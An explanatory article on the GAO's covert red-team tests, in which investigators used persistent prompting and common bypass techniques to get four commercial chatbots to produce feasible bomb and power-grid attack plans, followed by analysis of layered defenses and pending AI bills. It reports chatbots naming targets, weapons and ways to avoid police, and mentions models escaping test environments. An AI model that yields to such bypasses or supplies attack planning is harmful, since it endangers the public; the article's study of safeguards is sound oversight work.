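# Chatbot refusals as a weak first line of defense: the argument over the GAO attack-planning tests

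## What GAO tested and how chatbot safeguards work

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude answer typed requests in ordinary language on almost any subject. The companies that run them try to stop them from helping people commit violence. The safeguard users see most often is the refusal, in which the chatbot declines to answer a request it classifies as harmful. A safeguard is any measure an AI company takes against misuse, and others include filters, monitoring and account suspensions. Getting a model to give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented is called a bypass or, informally, a jailbreak.

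In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government on behalf of Congress, released the results of covert tests on four chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each resisted at first but eventually produced an attack plan that GAO considered feasible. The companies dispute parts of the method, but the larger argument is over what the results mean. Some commentators treat refusals as the first part of a layered defense, in which an attacker must get past every barrier, and ask what condition the other barriers are in. Others think the chatbots' failure is itself the danger.

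### How the tests came about

GAO mostly checks how federal agencies run their programs and spend their money, so testing commercial products without the makers' knowledge is unusual for the agency. Kevin Walsh, one of the two officials GAO lists as contacts for the work, said this in an interview that the agency produced, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

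Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat who was the ranking member of the Joint Economic Committee, asked GAO to describe how people could use commercially available AI to threaten national security and cause economic harm. Mascaro (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, that Hassan takes over the Senate's Homeland Security Committee in January 2027 and plans to hold one of its first hearings on AI risks. GAO conducted the audit from December 2025 to October 2026 and ran the tests in the spring. The summary page for GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* lists October 16, 2026 as the publication date and November 18 as the public release date.

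In the month the audit began, GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a short briefing on the malicious use of generative AI, warned that no current system was immune to misuse. It cited a finding by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, that nobody can fully secure any AI system. A successful bypass of the safeguards was therefore not much of a surprise in itself. The new tests could add some idea of what a person with an ordinary account would get from a bypass, and whether the material would hold up when checked in the physical world.

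### The design

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes two scenarios that investigators chose after discussions with experts. In the first, a malicious actor wants to build an improvised explosive device (IED), a homemade bomb, and cause mass casualties. In the second, the actor wants to cause economic harm by attacking the electrical grid. GAO identified the four most used generative AI platforms as of April 2026 (Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini) and randomly assigned two to each scenario. It published the results only under randomly assigned letters, A to D, so readers cannot tell which of the four is Platform A, which produced a bomb plan.

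Much of the procedural detail comes from the later pages of the report, which the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026) describes at length in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*. GAO chose the platforms using a survey and web-traffic data on US usage. Its investigators worked undercover from individual subscriber accounts, posing as ordinary people who knew little about AI. Meyer (2026), in the USA Today story *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks*, also describes them posing as ordinary users. The investigators began on the free versions and later paid for Claude Pro, Google AI Pro and SuperGrok, because the paid versions allow more use.

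GAO's investigators started with prompts they had written in advance, based on academic studies and on material from NIST and MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. None of these prepared prompts worked on any platform. The investigators then wrote more prompts during testing, and these eventually succeeded with the help of what GAO calls common bypass techniques. For safety reasons, GAO did not publish the prompts or the technical instructions the chatbots gave.

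GAO ended each test once the platform had produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without it. The tests therefore measured whether a patient user could get a plan within about three working days, not how a chatbot responds to a single dangerous request. Judging by the opening prompts, the safeguards handled single requests rather well.

### What the platforms produced

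All four tests ended in under 12 hours, with the following results.

| Platform | Method of attack | Target named |
|---|---|---|
| A | IED in a vehicle | A specific hotel in a major US city |
| B | IED in a vehicle | A specific convention center in a major US city |
| C | Drone attack on the electrical grid | Specific substations in a major US city |
| D | Firearms attack on the electrical grid | Specific substations in a major US city |

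FedScoop's article describes both grid plans as drone attacks. But GAO's table lists one with a drone and one with firearms, and Mascaro's account matches it.

The plans differed in how specific they were. Both bomb plans included an exact date and time, and Mascaro reported that the timing in at least one was based on public events that would draw large crowds. One of the two grid plans gave only a season and the other gave no timing, though the grid material did include maps and images.

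GAO next tried to find out whether the plans were sound, using research, surveillance and interviews with experts. Experts also helped it decide which parts of the plans it could check safely. According to Brinsa, they included a bomb squad commander and a director of operational continuity at an association of electric companies. Investigators visited suggested locations, found and photographed suggested materials, and checked whether buying them would trigger any reporting requirement. According to FedScoop, Walsh said the experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect.

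The investigators also found mistakes when they checked the information. In one case the roads were in the wrong place, Mascaro reported, and in another high walls would have made the targets difficult to see. GAO still judged all four sets of information sufficient to plan and execute an attack, because it defines information as "viable" if someone who had it "would likely be able to carry out" a plan based on it, as Brinsa reports. Information can meet that definition despite errors that someone on the spot would notice and correct. Meeting it doesn't guarantee that the attack would succeed, since traffic, weather and the police can all interfere.

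GAO also acknowledges that the information was not new. It says the platforms pulled existing information together into a workable plan within hours rather than weeks or months. That comparison is important in the debate that followed, but GAO measured only how long planning took with the platforms, not how long it would take without them.

### Three kinds of safeguard

In each test, GAO's prompts triggered the platform's safeguards. GAO gives the examples of a platform denying a request, removing information or suspending the account. These responses come from different mechanisms, which act at different times and fail in different ways.

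The first safeguard is training the model to refuse dangerous requests. A language model learns to write by predicting what comes next in large amounts of text. That training isn't designed to make it treat a request for bomb-making instructions differently from a request for a cake recipe, so developers train it further. People grade sample answers, and the model is adjusted to make the kinds of answers they preferred more likely, including refusals of dangerous requests. GAO's 2025 briefing lists this use of human feedback among the techniques that NIST has identified for countering misuse.

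The result is a strong tendency, since no line of code simply forbids a subject. The model has to work out from the wording whether a request is harmful, and the same words can come from a chemistry student, a novelist or someone planning a murder. According to GAO's briefing, the basic reason misuse is possible is that generative AI cannot easily tell harmless requests from malicious ones. Walsh explained the test results in a similar way, saying the technology cannot yet work out the motive behind a question. A model can therefore wrongly turn away the student or help the attacker.

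A classifier is a separate program that can block a user's request or the model's answer. It may screen requests before the model reads them, or answers before or shortly after they reach the user. Typically it scores how likely the text is to be harmful, and the company decides how high a score triggers a block. The briefing mentions two safeguards of roughly this type: filtering users' instructions and using separate AI systems to detect attacks. Because a classifier does not depend on the model's own training, it may still catch something the model should have refused to write. But it also works from text, so it has a similar problem judging motive.

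Account monitoring uses software, often backed by human reviewers, to search for patterns across a user's conversations. The company can respond with a warning, a restriction or a suspension. Monitoring is the safeguard best placed to notice questions that look innocent individually but may look suspicious together. Its weakness is that a review completed the next morning can stop someone from using the service again, but not from using an answer they have already read and copied.

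Users will find these mechanisms hard to tell apart. A denial may come from the model's training or from a classifier. When an answer disappears, a classifier is a likely cause, though a later review could also remove it. A suspension usually points to monitoring. GAO's summary table does not help much, because it combines all three responses in one question (did the platform deny requests, remove information or suspend the account?) and lists yes for each platform. A yes could mean one or more of these responses.

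According to Brinsa's reading of the full report, one company suspended the covert account, but only after testing had ended. Two others deleted portions of the chat history the day after testing, and GAO could not tell whether those deletions were safeguards or errors. All the actions against an account or its history that can be dated therefore came too late to affect the test. During testing, the obstacles investigators met were mostly refusals.

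### A third, a third and a third

The one indication of how often the chatbots refused comes from Walsh, who told the interviewer that GAO had discussed its more than 300 prompts with one of the companies, which FedScoop does not name. The company's representatives sorted the outcomes into rough thirds: benign answers, refusals, and responses that redirected the user toward something less harmful. Walsh remarked that this was almost a way of showing off the safeguards. But the investigators got the information they were after, and Walsh concluded that in this case the safeguards "didn't work".

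The three thirds account for all the answers and leave no category for harmful ones, yet GAO came away from every platform with an attack plan. The harmful answers may have been so few that they disappear when the shares are rounded to thirds. Or some of the material GAO used may have been counted as "benign" because no single answer looked dangerous by itself, and the plan emerged only when the investigators put the pieces together. OpenAI's letter to GAO gives the first explanation some support. Brinsa reports that the company reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found that three, a little under 1%, fell short of its current policy expectations. The numbers are close enough that these could be the "more than 300" responses Walsh had in mind, but that is not established.

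Either way, the breakdown shows why a count of refusals is a poor measure of protection against a persistent person. Suppose a chatbot handles 99 in 100 dangerous prompts correctly. Over 300 such prompts, it would fail about three times, and an attacker may need only a few failures. This is only a rough illustration, because prompts in a real conversation are not independent of each other. GAO was measuring whether the user eventually got the plan, while the company's representatives were classifying replies one at a time, so the two sets of figures can both be accurate.

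### Limits of the evidence

GAO ran one test on each platform. The Stochastic Parrot (2026), in *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans. The Coverage Split Over the Word "Failed"*, a machine-written comparison of news coverage, notes that GAO describes the sample as not statistically significant, and it quotes Walsh referring to "our single test of each of these companies". A single test can't show how often a user would succeed. If a patient user would succeed against a given platform only one time in five, a single test would still have a one-in-five chance of success, and that success would look the same in GAO's table as one against a platform where users always succeed.

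The four results together are harder to attribute to luck. If the chance of success had been one in five on every platform, four successes out of four would happen about once in 600 repetitions of the exercise. If the chance had been one in two, it would happen about once in 16, which is unusual but not astonishing. The tests are therefore decent evidence that success was not rare in spring 2026, at least for investigators working in this way. They don't show whether a platform's safeguards fail half the time or nearly always. They also can't be used to rank the companies, even if the reader knows which company each letter stands for, because investigators tried only one scenario on each platform, and a plan for a bomb may be easier or harder to obtain than a plan against the grid.

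GAO's investigators posed as users with little knowledge of AI, but they were professionals with working days to devote to the tests and a stock of prompts based on specialist literature. GAO acknowledges that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience. An amateur might take much longer, or might give up at the first refusals, and the prewritten prompts got no further than refusals on any platform. However, GAO describes the techniques that worked as common, and its investigators used less than half the time they had allowed themselves. The tests are probably better evidence of what a determined, well-prepared user can do than of what a curious or impulsive one can.

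The products have also changed since the tests, which took place roughly half a year before the report's release. Mascaro quotes Google's objection that GAO had tested earlier models, and all four companies told GAO that their products had since improved. That may well be true, but GAO's results do not show whether it is. All four platforms are services that companies run on their own computers. GAO did not test any open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, run and alter outside the developer's supervision. Developers cannot use account monitoring to detect misuse of those models.

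GAO also had no comparison group, which is a more serious gap for the argument over what the results mean. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much more a person can do with an AI model than with other available sources. Measuring it would require giving the same task to similar people with and without a chatbot, then comparing what they produced and how long they took. GAO had no one attempt the task with only a search engine and a library. The tests therefore did not establish GAO's statement that such planning would otherwise take weeks or months, though it may be a reasonable professional estimate.

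Finally, the investigators did not build a device or carry out an attack. According to Brinsa, GAO states plainly that it could not verify every step, for reasons of safety and time, and it is difficult to see how a public agency could have done otherwise. The evidence is therefore limited to the written plan, which experts read and judged to be workable. A bomb squad commander can say that a device would detonate if someone assembled it correctly, but the tests could not show how likely a beginner is to do so. Building things tends to require tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from practice and is hard to pass on in writing.

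## The argument that refusals are only the first of several barriers

GAO's tests ended with written plans. To carry one out, a person would still have to get materials, make something that works and reach the target without being stopped. In "A Weak First Lock" (2026), the domestic security news site Homeland Security Newswire therefore treated the chatbots' failure as the failure of one layer of defense, and asked which other barriers stand between a plan and an attack and which of those are unfinished. The article's details are unverified, so the barriers and numbers below are a reconstruction of the general argument and may differ from the article's own.

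### How the argument runs

People who make this argument start from GAO's main finding, that patient investigators got past the safeguards on four leading chatbots. They add that a plan injures nobody until someone carries it out, and that many of the obstacles to doing so have nothing to do with chatbots. In their view, the tests therefore assessed only one of several barriers.

Brinsa makes a related distinction between "a control and an outcome". The control is the refusal, and the outcome is the information the user ends up with. In the layered-defense argument, the distinction applies one stage later, so the chatbot's answer is an intermediate result and the outcome to worry about is an attack.

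The argument is reassuring only if the other barriers work well, in which case the chatbots' failure is mostly an embarrassment for four companies. If the other barriers have gaps, refusals may have been making up for them, and GAO has shown that refusals can't be relied on to do that. Either way, improving refusals is one of several possible repairs, and perhaps not the cheapest.

Researchers were dividing responsibility in a similar way before GAO released its results. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, examines how specific mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to an attack. (In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work backward to the causes.) The paper concludes with nine falsifiable predictions. It covers cyber, biological and chemical terrorism rather than firearms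 attacks on substations, but it also looks for the causes of an attack in a series of decisions by different organizations.

### The barriers between a plan and an attack

Five barriers cover most of what would stand in the way of GAO's four plans, though they could be divided differently. The first is the chatbot's own refusals, classifiers and account monitoring, which count as one barrier because someone who already has the plan has got past all of them.

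The next barrier is that someone may notice the planning. The AI company may see a pattern in a user's conversations and make a referral, a report to the police about a user who seems dangerous. A relative or a shop assistant may raise the alarm, or the police may already be watching the person for other reasons. This barrier has no fixed place in the order, since someone could notice at any time between the first conversation and the day of the attack.

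A would-be bomber also needs materials. Some of these are precursor chemicals, lawful products that can also be used to make explosives. Governments can restrict their sale or require sellers to report suspicious purchases, and chemical plants and warehouses have to guard larger stocks. This barrier has at least one gap. GAO's *Chemical Security* (2026) reports that a federal program through which high-risk chemical facilities vetted their staff for links to terrorism ended in 2023, and that the facilities cannot check the terrorist watchlist themselves.

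Lack of skill is an unusual barrier because nobody maintains it. It exists because building a working device depends partly on tacit knowledge, and it lasts only as long as most people who want to do harm are bad at building one. Of the barriers that come after refusals, it is the one a chatbot could most directly lower. GAO writes that advances in generative AI are "empowering lesser-skilled individuals by filling knowledge gaps".

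The last barrier is protection at the target, such as fences around substations, security staff in hotels and convention centers, and measures against drones. Spare grid equipment and hospital emergency teams are important too, but they are not counted here because they limit the damage from an attack without making attacks less frequent.

The plans GAO obtained would not all face the same barriers. For example, a firearms attack on the grid involves no homemade explosive, so controls on precursor chemicals would not prevent it. A single figure for the strength of the later barriers would average over quite different kinds of attack.

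### Reason's Swiss cheese model

The best-known model of layered defense comes from James Reason, a British psychologist who studied accidents in complex organizations. He compared a system's defenses to slices of Swiss cheese placed one behind another, with the holes as weaknesses. A hazard that passes through a hole in one slice will usually be stopped by the next. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* summarizes a medical version, in which the holes open and close at random and the patient is harmed when they all line up.

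Suppose a doctor prescribes ten times the right dose of a drug. The pharmacist will usually catch the mistake, and if not, the nurse may. The patient gets the wrong dose only when all three make a mistake on the same prescription, so this would rarely happen even if each of them were fairly careless.

Ronald Westrum, a safety expert, told a US advisory committee on blood safety in April 2000 that Reason's Swiss cheese model had become "the common language" for understanding complex accidents. He recalled a conference at which six speakers in a row had shown diagrams of it.

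Reason's model appeals partly because it draws attention away from whoever made the last mistake. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* sets out the two types of hole he identified. Active failures are errors or violations by people on the front line, such as the rushed pharmacist. Latent failures come from management or design and can go unnoticed for years. A chatbot that writes out an attack plan is roughly an active failure, though Reason had human workers in mind. The end of the vetting program for chemical facilities looks more like a latent one. Nothing need go wrong on the day such a program ends, but someone can use the hole until it is filled. When commentators ask which barriers are unfinished, they are mostly asking about latent failures.

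Reason's model describes accidents, however, and attacks are deliberate. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* notes that the picture draws attention to randomness "as opposed to deliberate action". A wrong dose gets past a tired nurse by chance, whereas an attacker can look for weak points. When their prewritten prompts failed on all four platforms, GAO's investigators kept trying until they found weaknesses.

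For accidents, a barrier can be measured by how often a hazard happens to meet a hole. An attacker with time to spare can search for a hole, so the measure should be whether they can find one before they give up or get caught. This makes the consequences of a failed try very important. A user who meets a refusal can type another message a few seconds later, often losing nothing, while someone who makes a suspicious purchase or runs into a guard at a substation may not get a second try. An average failure rate is therefore probably less misleading for the physical barriers than for refusals.

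### The arithmetic of layers

The layered-defense argument has a simple mathematical form. Call the share of attempts that a barrier fails to stop its failure rate, so that a rate of 0.1 means one attempt in ten gets through. If the barriers fail independently (getting past one makes it neither more nor less likely that the same person gets past the next), then:

expected attacks = number of attempts × the failure rates of all the barriers, multiplied together

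The table applies this to 1,000 attempts in three cases. All the numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

| Barrier | Strong refusals | Weak refusals | Weak refusals, and the chatbot adds skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot safeguards | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Someone noticing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Control of materials | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Lack of skill | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Protection of the target | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
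| Expected attacks | 0.6 | 5.4 | 10.8 |

With strong refusals, the chatbot turns away 900 of the 1,000. Of the 100 who are left, 50 escape notice, 10 of those also get the materials, and 3 of those have the skill to use them. Protection at the target stops most of what remains, leaving an expected 0.6 attacks, or about six if the same situation arose ten times. The chance of at least one attack in any single run of 1,000 attempts is about 45%.

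None of the later barriers is especially effective in this example. Half of the attempts escape notice, and three in ten people have the necessary skill. But an attempt must get past all four later barriers, and together they stop 994 of every 1,000 attempts that reach them. The layered-defense argument rests on this reasonable point, which explains how GAO could obtain four workable plans in four tries while actual attacks of this kind remain rare.

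If the refusals stop only one attempt in ten and nothing else changes, 900 people reach the later barriers instead of 100. Those barriers are as effective as before, but the expected number of attacks rises ninefold to 5.4, and the chance of at least one rises above 99%.

If noticing alone had to make up for this, the companies, the police and the public, who together had been missing one attempt in two, could miss only about one in 18. If all four later barriers improved by the same proportion, each would have to let through about 42% fewer attempts than before. Improvements on that scale may be possible, but they would take money and years of work.

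The load could also weaken the later barriers. Police officers who receive nine times as many referrals will probably give each one less attention. If this raised the failure rate for noticing from 0.5 to 0.8, the expected number of attacks would rise again, from 5.4 to about 8.6. The simple formula leaves this out because it treats every barrier as if it had unlimited staff.

It also gives the first barrier no special importance, because halving any one of the five failure rates halves the expected number of attacks. Someone deciding where to spend the next million dollars should therefore look for the rate that is cheapest to halve, which could well mean something routine, such as restoring a lapsed vetting program.

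### Barriers that fail together

The last column of the table is more troubling. There the chatbot lets people through its safeguards and also teaches them, so six in ten have enough skill instead of three in ten. This doubles the expected number of attacks again, to 10.8.

The formula still gives the right answer here if the numbers put into it are right. But an agency that estimated the skill barrier from the records of past bombers, who had no chatbot to consult, would put in 0.3, predict 5.4 attacks and be wrong by half. The failure rate for skill now depends on what happened earlier, when the person was talking to the chatbot, and the assumption of independence rules that out. Inspectors who checked each barrier separately could easily miss the problem.

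It is safer to estimate, for each barrier, the share who would get through *among the people who have already got past all the earlier ones*, because those people aren't a random sample. In the earlier case of strong refusals, only 100 of the 1,000 get past the chatbot. If these are the most patient and resourceful of the group, perhaps 90 of them have the skill to carry out a plan, even though only 300 of the original 1,000 do. The expected number of attacks is then 1.8 instead of 0.6, although the average failure rate of every barrier is the same as before, because many of the people the refusals screened out would have failed anyway.

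The same problem exists on a smaller scale inside the chatbot barrier. Suppose the model's training and a separate classifier each miss one dangerous request in ten. If their misses were unrelated, only one in 100 would get past both. But both have to infer intent from text, so a request that gets past the model may well get past the classifier too. In the worst case, they miss the same requests and the classifier adds nothing. The real figure is presumably between one in 100 and one in ten, which is a wide range for judging a product's safety.

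AI may also affect other parts of the formula. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Subrahmanian (2026) considers AI more likely to lower the barriers to extremist propaganda, recruitment and planning, while also strengthening counterterrorism tools, than to transform terrorism overnight. More effective recruitment would raise the number of attempts, which is a fixed input in the formula. If there were 1,500 attempts instead of 1,000, every result in the table would rise by half.

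Better counterterrorism tools would have the opposite effect. If AI helped the authorities notice more would-be attackers, so that a quarter of attempts escaped notice instead of half, the expected number of attacks would fall from 10.8 back to 5.4. So the barriers can affect one another in ways that reduce the risk. Even a refusal that fails to stop someone leaves a record, and a company that reviews it may notice a person it would otherwise have missed, though companies may not do this reliably.

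### People who go on without the chatbot

The calculations so far are misleading mainly because they treat a refusal as the end of the attempt. When a pharmacist stops a wrong prescription, the patient doesn't try to get the wrong dose from another pharmacy. But a person refused by one chatbot can try another, or use a search engine or a library, and GAO itself says that the information in its plans was not new.

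Someone refused by one chatbot can try others. If four chatbots each turn away nine people in ten, and the results are independent, a person who tries all four has about a 34% chance of getting help from at least one. If three of the companies then perfected their safeguards while the fourth let its own weaken until its chatbot turned away only one person in ten, that chance would rise to 90%. Successive barriers multiply an attacker's difficulties because the attacker must get past all of them, but an attacker needs help from only one chatbot, so the weakest one available largely determines how much protection the group provides. The group also includes open-weight models that are capable enough to help.

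People who go on with no chatbot at all need a second term in the formula:

expected attacks = (people the chatbot helps × their chance of success) + (people it refuses × the share who go on anyway × their chance of success without it)

This example uses the same invented numbers for the later barriers and again assumes that a chatbot's help doubles the share of people with enough skill from 0.3 to 0.6. Someone with help then has a 1.2% chance of getting past all four later barriers, compared with 0.6% for someone without it. The next table shows how much the strength of refusals matters under different assumptions.

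| What refused people do | Expected attacks, strong refusals | Expected attacks, weak refusals |
|---|---|---|
| All give up | 1.2 | 10.8 |
| Half go on without the chatbot | 3.9 | 11.1 |
| All go on without the chatbot | 6.6 | 11.4 |
| All go on, and the chatbot would have added no skill | 6.0 | 6.0 |

(The top left figure is 1.2 and not the earlier 0.6 because the 100 people who get past strong refusals now benefit from the chatbot's help.)

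If everyone gives up when refused, strong refusals prevent eight in nine attacks. If half continue anyway, strong refusals still prevent about two-thirds. If everyone continues, they prevent a little over 40%, and all of that benefit comes from keeping skills from people who lack them. In the last row, strong refusals prevent no attacks, so a company could publish an excellent refusal rate without the public being any safer.

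So the value of a refusal depends on how many people give up and on how much the chatbot would have helped them (the uplift). GAO measured neither, but its comparison of hours with weeks or months suggests how refusals could matter even when the information is available elsewhere. A longer search gives an impulsive person more time to lose interest and other people more time to notice. In the formula, this would lower both the share who go on and their chance of success.

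The same formula can make refusals look more important than the simple version did. Suppose a chatbot's help improved an attacker's skill and also halved the chance that anyone stopped the attacker at the target, raising that barrier's failure rate from 0.2 to 0.6. Each person with help would then have a 3.6% chance of success, six times that of someone without it. Even if every refused person went on alone, strong refusals would cut the expected number of attacks from 33 to 9. Treating refusals as just one barrier in a row makes less sense the more of the later barriers a chatbot can help someone get past.

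## The argument that the chatbot's failure is itself the danger

A chatbot arguably shouldn't count as a barrier at all. A fence or a security guard can only hinder an attacker, but a chatbot that fails to refuse helps the attacker, who is then better off than if the chatbot had never existed. On this view, an AI company is more like the manufacturer of a hazardous product than a hotel's security firm, and its safeguards exist to contain a hazard it created. Focusing on fences and vetting programs would then let the company off too lightly, because it shifts the work to the police, the power companies and the taxpayer.

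No single document makes this whole argument, but it can be assembled from the reasoning of GAO, Senator Hassan and several supporters of federal regulation. The plans give it some support. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), both platforms that produced bomb plans suggested ways to avoid law enforcement attention, and the two that produced grid plans named specific drone and firearm models and explained how to acquire them. Anyone who relies on later barriers to make up for weak refusals therefore has to account for chatbots giving advice on at least two of them, detection and access to materials.

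### Hours instead of weeks

What worries GAO is less the information itself, which was already public, than how quickly the platforms assembled it into a plan.

Time matters partly because a long preparation gives other people more chances to notice. Suppose that someone's research would take eight weeks, and that in each week there is a one-in-ten chance that a relative or the police will notice something. The chance that somebody notices before the research is finished is about 57%. If a chatbot reduces the work to less than a week, the chance is 10% at most. (These numbers are invented, and they probably exaggerate the effect. Reading at home is the part of a plot that other people are least likely to see, and a chatbot does much less to shorten the buying and building.)

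GAO also expects AI to help people with few skills the most. A beginner might get a plan they could never have put together alone, while an experienced bomb-maker would save a few days of reading, and there are far more beginners than experts. But beginners are the least able to spot mistakes. One who depends on the chatbot for everything may not discover an error like the misplaced roads in one of GAO's plans until they act on the plan.

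According to FedScoop, GAO concluded that if its investigators had been malicious and had carried out the plans, they "could have caused grave harm". People who see refusals as only the first of several defenses would stress that the harm depends on carrying out the plans. Their opponents would answer that a company shouldn't supply the plan, however many obstacles remain.

### Who is in control of the product

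In an interview reported by FedScoop, GAO's Kevin Walsh said the results are evidence that the chatbots are "not fully in the control of the companies that are operating them." According to ABC News, Walsh also told reporters that "in its current state, this technology can be dangerous" and that its misuse is a growing risk to the country.

Walsh added that these products are built to assist and, because they cannot judge motives, they assist good and bad users alike. This suggests a commercial reason for weak refusals as well as a technical one. A company whose chatbot turns away too many students and novelists quickly loses customers. Most victims of an attack are not customers, and the attack may never happen or be traced to a particular chatbot. A company that weighs only its own costs will therefore tend to refuse less than the public would like.

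There is some evidence that companies can do a lot to limit how often their chatbots help people who simply ask for help with an attack. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten chatbots with the kind of requests a would-be attacker might make. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that eight of them helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI in 97% of responses, while Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time. Differences that large are hard to blame on a technical limit that all the companies share. But Claude, which did best at discouraging users in those tests, was one of the four chatbots that GAO's investigators got past. There is less reason, then, to think that any company can stop a person who keeps trying.

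Supporters of regulation conclude that the companies shouldn't set their own standards. A coalition letter to the Senate published by ARI (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called for binding government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. It described the companies' voluntary commitments as a step forward that reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow them to." The letter is dated September 16, two months before GAO's release, and rests mainly on incidents in which AI systems escaped human control. GAO's tests added to a campaign already under way for other reasons, which matters a good deal for what the bills contain.

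### Hassan's prediction

Senator Hassan went further than GAO, saying that if Congress does not act, "it is a question of when — not if" somebody uses AI to plan and carry out a major attack. GAO made no recommendations, according to Lichtenberg's *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks* (2026), so the argument that the test results call for a new law is Hassan's own. From January, Hassan will be able to press that argument as head of the Senate's Homeland Security Committee.

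Part of the prediction has arguably come true already. ABC News reports that, according to the authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings. GAO's tests can't show whether AI made those attacks deadlier or more likely.

Taken literally, "when, not if" is true of almost any risk that continues for long enough. Suppose the chance of a major AI-assisted attack is 5% a year. The chance of at least one is then about 40% over ten years and 92% over fifty. If a new law halved the yearly risk, those figures would fall to about 22% and 72%. That would be a great achievement, even though an attack would still be likely in the long run. Hassan's argument needs a reason to think legislation would lower the yearly risk by a worthwhile amount, which depends on what the legislation says.

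### The three bills

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

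They differ in who does the checking and how much a company must prove:

| Bill | Who examines the models | Main requirement | Conventional attack plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards | Outside the July version's definition of catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Approval before release | Depends on the tests for approval |
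| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government-set safety standards | Depends on the standards |

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsors the revised FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced an earlier version in July with Trahan among the co-sponsors, but he has not formally joined the revised bill. The July version would have stopped states from adding their own rules on several of the same subjects, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

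Under the July version, large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and pay for an outside audit every year. The largest would also have to hire a licensed organization to judge whether their precautions were adequate. Each violation could cost up to $1 million a day. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Commerce Secretary could suspend it by emergency order.

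Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime, in which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, in their judgment. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally or released them, and the models would have to meet government standards. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. It is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties, since its sponsors are the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy.

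### Would the bills cover a car bomb?

The July text of the FRONTIER Act gives the clearest answer, and it is probably no. As the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines it, a catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A large vehicle bomb at a convention center could certainly reach the casualty threshold. But the incident must also be of a listed type:

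- The model helps someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, and the help is not publicly available.
- The model acts without meaningful human oversight, and its conduct is a cyberattack or would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

GAO's plans don't fit any of these well. The list of weapons does not include conventional bombs, firearms or drones. A person would carry out the attack, so the model would not be acting without human oversight. A chatbot that gives in to a persistent user is doing what that user wants, so it is not evading the user's control. The rest of the bill suggests that its drafters had in mind systems that escape control by themselves, though one could argue that the chatbot has evaded its developer's control, since Walsh used similar language.

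The definition also excludes information that is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model of this kind. This is almost the opposite of GAO's reasoning, which is that the facts were public and assembling them was the dangerous part. Under the bill, a company could reply that public facts don't count. A court might decide that a finished plan is not "substantially similar" to fifty scattered web pages, but the wording leaves room to argue that it is.

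A bypass by itself would not normally have to be reported either. The July bill requires companies to report "critical safety incidents", which include stolen model files, loss of control, and a model deceiving its own developer. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, observes that three of the four triggers require no harm, so the government would learn about a good deal but could "still only act on large events". Talking a chatbot into writing a bomb plan would fall outside most of these triggers unless the attack took place, and perhaps even then.

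Whether the MONITOR Act would cover conventional attack planning depends on what tests a model must pass to win approval. Schiff's reasons for legislating point toward larger risks. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) wrote in September about researchers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" and proposed independent monitors inside the companies. Those monitors could check for conventional attack planning, but only if it were part of their job.

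The SAFE AI Act leaves more room, because the government would set the safety standards and could include resistance to ordinary bomb plots. Its liability rule looks less useful here, because it covers unintended actions that models take against third parties. That fits a model that hacks a company much better than one that writes instructions for a human attacker. The sponsors were thinking of models that hack companies. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), a statement her office issued the day after GAO's release, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs complained that companies "write their own rules" while their models break out of test environments and hack other firms. None of the three sponsors mentioned GAO's tests.

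### What follows from four bypasses

The four results show that the problem goes beyond one careless company, but they can't establish a need for regulation by themselves. The industry's shared weakness could come from commercial incentives, which a law can change, or from a technical limit that no law can remove. Walsh's two main remarks have different implications for regulation. If the companies lack control of their products, it seems natural to demand that they get it. But if nobody knows how to make a chatbot judge motives, Congress can't require it without making chatbots refuse far more of what honest users ask.

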